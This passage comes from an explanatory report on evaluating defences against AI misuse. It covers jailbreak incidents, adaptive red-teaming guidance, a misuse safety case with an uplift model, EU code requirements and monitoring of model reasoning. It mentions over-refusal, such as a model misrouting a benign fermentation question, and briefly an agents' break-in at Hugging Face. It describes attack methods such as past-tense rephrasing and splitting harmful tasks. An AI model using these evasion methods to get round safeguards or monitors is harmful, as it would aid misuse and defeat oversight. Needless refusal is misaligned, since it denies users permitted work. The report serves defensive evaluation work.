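None of these reports gives the share of misuse that involved defeating a safeguard, and uneven detection would bias any such figure. Suppose 100 people misuse a model with strange-looking jailbreaks and 900 do so with ordinary requests. If the developer catches 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, it finds 60 jailbreakers and 45 others. Jailbreaks would make up 57% of known cases but 10% of actual misuse. If skilled attackers hide their jailbreaks well, known cases could instead understate the share.

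Gleave mentions reports from 2026 that the jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If accurate, they would be evidence that violent groups consider safeguards an obstacle worth overcoming, but they don't establish that the training works. For the same year, the Center for AI Safety reports Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba used almost 29 million exchanges to copy Claude's capabilities. Misuse on that scale can consist of requests that are each unremarkable.

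### Realistic threat models and a thin record

Cybercrime and fraud incidents support a threat model in which the attacker has ordinary access, a plausible cover story and enough patience to divide a task into parts. Most fixed benchmarks do not test for this kind of attacker. FAR.AI's benchmark, for instance, does not count attacks that only turn a harmful request into an innocent one, so a model could pass and still help someone who uses that method.

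Stopping such attackers requires information from more than one message. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, despite the harm to its customer relations. Such records could also help it find a harmful project spread over many harmless requests, though keeping them somewhat reduces privacy.

None of the misuse cases above involved machine-optimised attacks. Criminals may still start using them, because simpler methods may only have been enough so far, and AI agents now make such attacks easier to develop.

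Incidents are least informative about mass-casualty weapons, the harm developers have focused their safeguards on. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first major attack of this kind as still to come and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how it might happen. The absence of a known attack could be due to strong safeguards or to a shortage of people who have both the intention and a laboratory, so it cannot show how much the safeguards contribute.

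## What a defence must show to be called comprehensive

There is no agreed definition of a comprehensive defence. The main guidance documents describe how to test a safeguard and argue from the results, but leave each developer to choose what counts as good enough. A developer has to decide before release whether its safeguards will withstand attacks, so it cannot wait to learn this from incidents.

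The word "comprehensive" also means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) holds that an attack outside a defence's stated limits is useful research but does not break the defence, because its designers never claimed to stop it. For example, if developers claim only that a filter stops harmful requests in English, its failure in Finnish does not disprove their claim. A filter described as comprehensive, however, has to cover every kind of attacker likely to reach the system.

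### The guidance from 2019

Much of the later guidance goes back to the 2019 paper "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", which was written mainly with image classifiers in mind and was meant to be updated. It treats robustness as a negative goal, since a designer has to show that no attack works. Random testing is nearly useless for this. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so testers have to search for failures deliberately.

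Carlini and colleagues ask designers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because otherwise no experiment could refute the claim that a defence works. They also ask designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Running standard attacks with default settings is not enough, so designers should ask why those attacks might fail against this particular defence, and adapt them or invent new ones. The paper also discourages tests in which the attacker doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini once published such a test to show that some defences failed even then, and later regretted not making that purpose explicit.

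A defence may rely on a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random choices for every input meet both conditions. A fixed secret number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### From requirements to a safety case

A company that runs a chatbot faces problems that a paper about a classifier can leave aside, such as what to do when someone finds a new attack after launch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out a five-step process for developers:

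1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit what users can get from the system, those that keep attackers out, and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence from red teaming, fixed tests or automated attacks, and have third parties either collect it or assess it.
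4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

A developer who follows these steps in order commits to a requirement before seeing the results. This makes the requirement harder to weaken afterwards, but the developer can still choose a weak one at the start.

The final step amounts to writing a safety case, an argument from evidence that the system is safe enough to use. The simplest argument is that the model cannot give serious help with the harm in question, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability case. Once a model can give such help, the developer has to base the argument on safeguards instead.

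*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a case of this second kind for an imaginary developer. The developer claims that its assistant, with safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a stated threshold. To support the claim, it pays a red team large sums for getting harmful requests answered. The red-teamers know how the safeguards work, can buy jailbreaks on black markets as real attackers could, and own no shares in the company, since shareholders might be tempted to go easy on it. The developer plots each red-teamer's hours spent against requests fulfilled. Each answer counts as a fraction of a fulfilled request, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer).

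Account bans need separate treatment because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure to account for illegal methods the team cannot try.

The developer then has to work out whether the delay is long enough to matter. Clymer and colleagues do this with what they call an uplift model:

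$$p_{post}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{pre}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here *r* is the number of requests an attacker makes, *Q* is the number they would make per day with an unguarded model, and *E(r)* is the extra time they need to evade the safeguards. The functions *p_pre* and *p_post* give the chance of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards. The equation means that safeguards delay the attacker's progress but do not otherwise change it.

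Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, can get five a day from an unguarded model, and then has a 10% chance of success. Half of attackers give up after 30 days and the other half after 90. Without safeguards, every attacker has the answers after 20 days, so 20 attempts a year would produce two successes on average. If evading the safeguards takes 40 days, the answers arrive on day 60, when half the attackers have already quit, and the expected number of successes falls to one. If it takes 80 days, everyone quits first. But raising the evasion time from two days to eight would achieve nothing, because both groups would finish before day 30. Real attackers' patience varies more smoothly, but the value of a safeguard still depends on how long they will persist, and no red team can measure that.

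Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without any assistant and compares the difference with its threshold. It keeps testing after launch and promises to fix its safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed time to carry out their plans.

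The case is weakest where it relies on expert judgement to estimate the number of attackers and their patience, to choose the harmful requests, and to support the claim that only one route to harm matters. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, so the developer would need a separate argument about skilled groups. It also fits poorly where a few answers could cause great harm within days, because the developer would not have time to react. Its main advantage over a bare success rate is that critics can see each assumption, change it and check whether the conclusion still holds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes it as one possible route from test results to deployment decisions.

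### What the EU code and other standards require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with binding obligations under the AI Act. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

Signatories must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The chapter does not define "sufficiently" with a number or test. Each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and adds a safety margin in case attackers get around its safeguards. The more a company's argument depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

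Testers must be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. They should have enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search for evaluators fails.

Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, told The Cognitive Revolution that his organisation needs on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models. A red team that stopped after the suggested minimum of twenty business days, or four weeks, might therefore stop just before finding one.

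A signatory must explain in its report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable developments would invalidate that explanation. It must update the report when one of these developments occurs, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. This is the closest official counterpart to the continuous testing in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, though six months is a long time in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

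Other standards are still being developed. NIST released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) for a second round of public comment in January 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It has also said it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has a definite pass mark, but it covers only known, static attacks.

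### Criteria on which the sources converge

No single document contains all nine criteria below, but each is supported by several documents or by the experiments on published defences.

| What the developer should provide | Reason | Is it contested? |
|---|---|---|
| A stated threat model | Otherwise no result could refute the claim | No |
| Attackers who know the defence | A design rarely stays secret once many people use the system | Partly: how much secrecy may count |
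| Budgets raised until success levels off | A test that stops early measures the tester's patience | Yes |
| Human attackers | People find attacks that automated searches miss | Partly: they are expensive and hard to compare |
| Audited judges | Grading errors become errors in the success rate | Partly: some would avoid judges altogether |
| Measured over-refusal and running cost | A system that refuses everything resists every jailbreak | Yes: how much is acceptable |
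| Tests of the whole system | Attackers can exploit gaps between safeguards | Yes, as a research aim |
| Access for outsiders | Developers have an interest in passing their own tests | Partly: what outsiders may see and publish |
| A plan for finding and fixing new attacks | Far more people attack a system after launch than before | Partly: how quickly to respond |

The budget criterion is the hardest to satisfy. In the late-2025 competition on hidden prompt injections, attack success never levelled off as the budget grew, so a developer who waits for a plateau might never finish testing. Clymer and colleagues instead extrapolate from the red team's results, and signatories of the EU code need only match realistic attackers. A developer can reconcile these approaches by publishing the full curve of attack success against budget.

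Official guidance pays too little attention to judges. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could install the judge as an output filter and block whatever it flags. The defence would then score perfectly, even though every harmful reply the judge misses would still reach the attacker. A filter that resembles the judge would also inflate the score, but by less. The judge should therefore be independent of the defence, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. The EU code requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the office may ask for more. If 2% of attacks succeeded, five samples would have only about a 10% chance of including a success.

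The top-level claim of Clymer and colleagues' safety case concerns only risk, not over-refusal, so an assistant that refused everything would satisfy it. They warn that excessive caution burdens companies, and the EU code encourages methods that preserve beneficial uses, but nobody has established an acceptable rate of over-refusal. Gleave says that Fable 5 once treated his question about how sake ferments as a biology query and passed it to a weaker model. A company might accept far more mistakes of this kind to prevent a pandemic than to prevent rude poems.

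Testing the whole system can include testing some parts separately. Treating account bans separately is sensible because it makes the measurements steadier. But someone also has to test the parts together to find faults in the connections between them, such as the software bug in Anthropic's first bounty.

Outside access is most useful when evaluators can publish unfavourable results. Signatories of the EU code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can compare the least safeguarded versions with the others to see what the safeguards contribute. Because they would also be valuable to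 a thief, there is good reason to vet anyone given access to the least safeguarded versions.

How quickly a developer should respond depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily and would shorten it for faster threats. To respond, developers also need a way for outsiders to report what they find. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

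### "Our filter cuts attack success from 80% to 2%"

Suppose a company wants to release a model because a new filter cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 2%. A filter that blocked 97.5% of all messages at random would achieve the same reduction, since 2.5% of 80% is 2%. Unless the company also reports what share of harmless messages its filter blocks, readers cannot tell whether the filter recognises attacks at all.

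Much else is missing:

- The company hasn't said who the attackers were or what they wanted. If the harmful requests covered 50 subjects equally, a 2% success rate could mean that the filter fails completely on one of them, and that one could be bioweapons.
- The 2% has no unit. If it is the chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If it is the share of requests that anyone managed to get answered after thousands of tries, it is much more impressive.
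- The sample size matters too. One success on 50 requests is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%.
- The company may have used attacks that predate the filter, which reveal little about attackers who adapt to it, as PIGuard's results showed.
- The company has not reported how much effort the attackers made, whether success was still rising when they stopped, or whether any skilled people took part.
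- A judge awarded the 2%, and its error rate on these replies is unknown. If the company trained the filter on the judge's verdicts, the two may miss the same attacks.
- The company may have tested the filter on its own, although customers will use it with refusal training, account rules and tools. The other layers could make the product stronger than the figure implies, while the tools could give attackers new ways in.
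- Nobody outside the company has checked the result, and there is no plan for the day when someone posts a working jailbreak online.

Even with complete answers, the company could not decide whether to release the model without also stating how much harm the remaining successful attacks could do and how much risk it accepts.

A claim that could support deployment might read as follows (all figures are invented): "We want to stop novices with up to $30,000 from getting help with biological weapons. Thirty paid experts who knew our design spent 3,000 hours attacking the complete service. The fastest took 60 hours to get a full set of useful answers. Biologists checked every answer our judge accepted and a sample of those it rejected. The filter blocks 0.1% of ordinary conversations and adds 4% to running costs. An outside laboratory repeated the test. We expect these novices to give up within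 40 hours, for reasons set out in our safety case. If a new attack reduces the time needed to get a full set of useful answers to less than 40 hours, we will restrict access within a week." This claim is specific enough for critics to challenge particular parts of it, such as the 40-hour estimate.

### Simple problems or realistic ones

This standard suits a company about to release a product. Researchers disagree about whether it also suits academic work, where a small team may want to learn how attacks and defences function without evaluating a whole service.

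Schwinn and colleagues argue that a typical study combines too many problems. Researchers must collect harmful requests, optimise an attack on some substitute goal, such as making the model begin with "Sure", and then ask another model whether the reply is harmful. An error at any stage can change the result. Schwinn and colleagues believe today's automated attacks are weak mainly because their search algorithms are poor. If so, researchers can improve the algorithms without first agreeing on what counts as harm.

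They suggest narrower tests, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a simple program can detect. They also propose training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden input. The attack succeeds if the key appears, so no judge is needed. Because researchers know in advance that a successful input exists, a failed jailbreak would show that the attack was inadequate. Companies could hide keys behind their real defences and let academics attack those defences without revealing how they work.

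If the hidden input in such a test were a string of random tokens and nothing in the model's behaviour guided the search towards it, even an excellent jailbreak algorithm would fail, because it could only guess. The test is informative only if the lock fails for the same reasons that refusal training does, and showing that it does would take research.

Schwinn and colleagues also recommend that academics work mainly on open models, where everyone can attack the same system. Making even a 7-billion-parameter model robust remains an unsolved problem, so researchers don't need to study the latest products. For closed models, they ask companies to offer researchers fixed versions for a guaranteed period. They want shared leaderboards, and they want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code or that fall outside established test frameworks. Discouraging attacks outside those frameworks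 is hard to reconcile with their view that adaptive attacks remain crucial, because an attack designed for one new defence will rarely belong to an established framework.

The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that progress on simplified problems may not carry over to real threats. Image defences that withstood small pixel changes sometimes failed when an attacker changed the colours. People rather than optimisation programs discovered that most leading language models of the time would comply with a harmful request if it was put in the past tense. Real attackers also face input filters, output filters and monitoring together, and may exploit the connections between them. For example, no experiment on a model with a hidden key would have revealed the bug in Anthropic's bounty. Another objection is that AI is advancing so fast that solutions to small problems will soon be obsolete.

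Rando and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis. They list seven ways research on attacks has become harder, grouped under defining problems, solving them and evaluating the solutions. They find that six apply to jailbreaks. In their view, existing defences for language models are ad hoc and nobody can analyse the resulting system's security in a well-defined way. They fear that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. The two papers differ mostly in emphasis, with Rando and colleagues giving detailed case studies of what has gone wrong and Schwinn and colleagues concentrating on remedies.

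Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. both complain that companies change their models without notice, although Rando et al. accept that quick patches protect users. Schwinn et al. propose fixed research versions, which would let a company keep patching its public service while researchers studied an unchanging copy.

Schwinn and colleagues also promised to review their arguments a year or more after publication, and invited critics to join in. The *Claudini* results have since supported their case for developing attacks on simple targets. But the evidence on how long deployed safeguards last came from bounties and competitions, which need judges, money and real systems. Simple problems therefore seem useful for developing attacks but poorly suited to certifying products. This is compatible with the proposal from Schwinn and colleagues, which they describe as a complement to realistic testing.

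### Why Gleave became less pessimistic

Gleave doubted for most of a decade that anyone would solve adversarial robustness. In the 2026 interview, he says defenders now seem to have the advantage, if they use the right technology, on one important problem, which is stopping a model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many messages.

One of Gleave's reasons is that different kinds of layers, such as refusal training, separate filters and account bans, are increasingly hard to bypass repeatedly. Another is that harmful help from a language model is much harder to obtain than a wrong label on an image. An image attack has to flip only one decision, while a jailbroken model has to interpret the harmful aim correctly and pursue it coherently for thousands of tokens, without refusing or being flagged by a monitor. Even when his team jailbreaks a model, Gleave finds it hard to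 keep the harmful plan out of the model's written reasoning, where a monitor can detect it.

Longer tasks help the defender because they give a monitor more chances to detect an attack. Suppose a poor monitor has only a 1% chance of detecting an attack in each passage of 100 tokens. It would catch a single 5,000-token answer about 39% of the time, but would almost certainly catch an attacker who needed 20 such answers. These figures assume that detection in each passage is independent, but an attack that evades the monitor in one passage may well evade it in all of them.

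Gleave has a similar worry about probes. They read the same internal activations that the model uses to decide whether to refuse, so an input that confuses the model may confuse the probe too. This worry is compatible with the evidence in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that probes complement external filters, because that experiment did not compare the probe's errors with the model's own failures to refuse.

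Gleave's optimism also depends on developers being able to respond after a jailbreak succeeds. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a developer can cheaply retrain an external filter after discovering a new jailbreak. An attacker who uses a jailbreak widely is therefore likely to lose it, much as hackers lose an undisclosed software flaw once someone notices the attacks. Account bans are a weaker obstacle because resellers make new accounts easy to get. Gleave would require a minimum deposit, so that attackers lose money with each banned account but users don't have to identify themselves.

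This is consistent with the poor results of published defences under adaptive attack. Those experiments mostly tested one defence at a time, and the defence could not change during the attack, whereas Gleave describes a service with several layers and staff who respond to attacks. Even so, he thinks current safeguards probably would not stop a state or a well-funded criminal gang. His argument also does not extend to open-weight models, which FAR.AI has always broken within a few hours.

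Gleave is more pessimistic about knowledge that serves both attack and defence. He says OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because closed models refused to help analyse the attack. Safeguards strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many defenders, so developers will have to answer many ambiguous requests, and some of the answers will help criminals. He expects safeguards mainly to give society time to protect itself in other ways. In cybersecurity that means installing fixes within days, but he has heard of hospitals that take more than a year.
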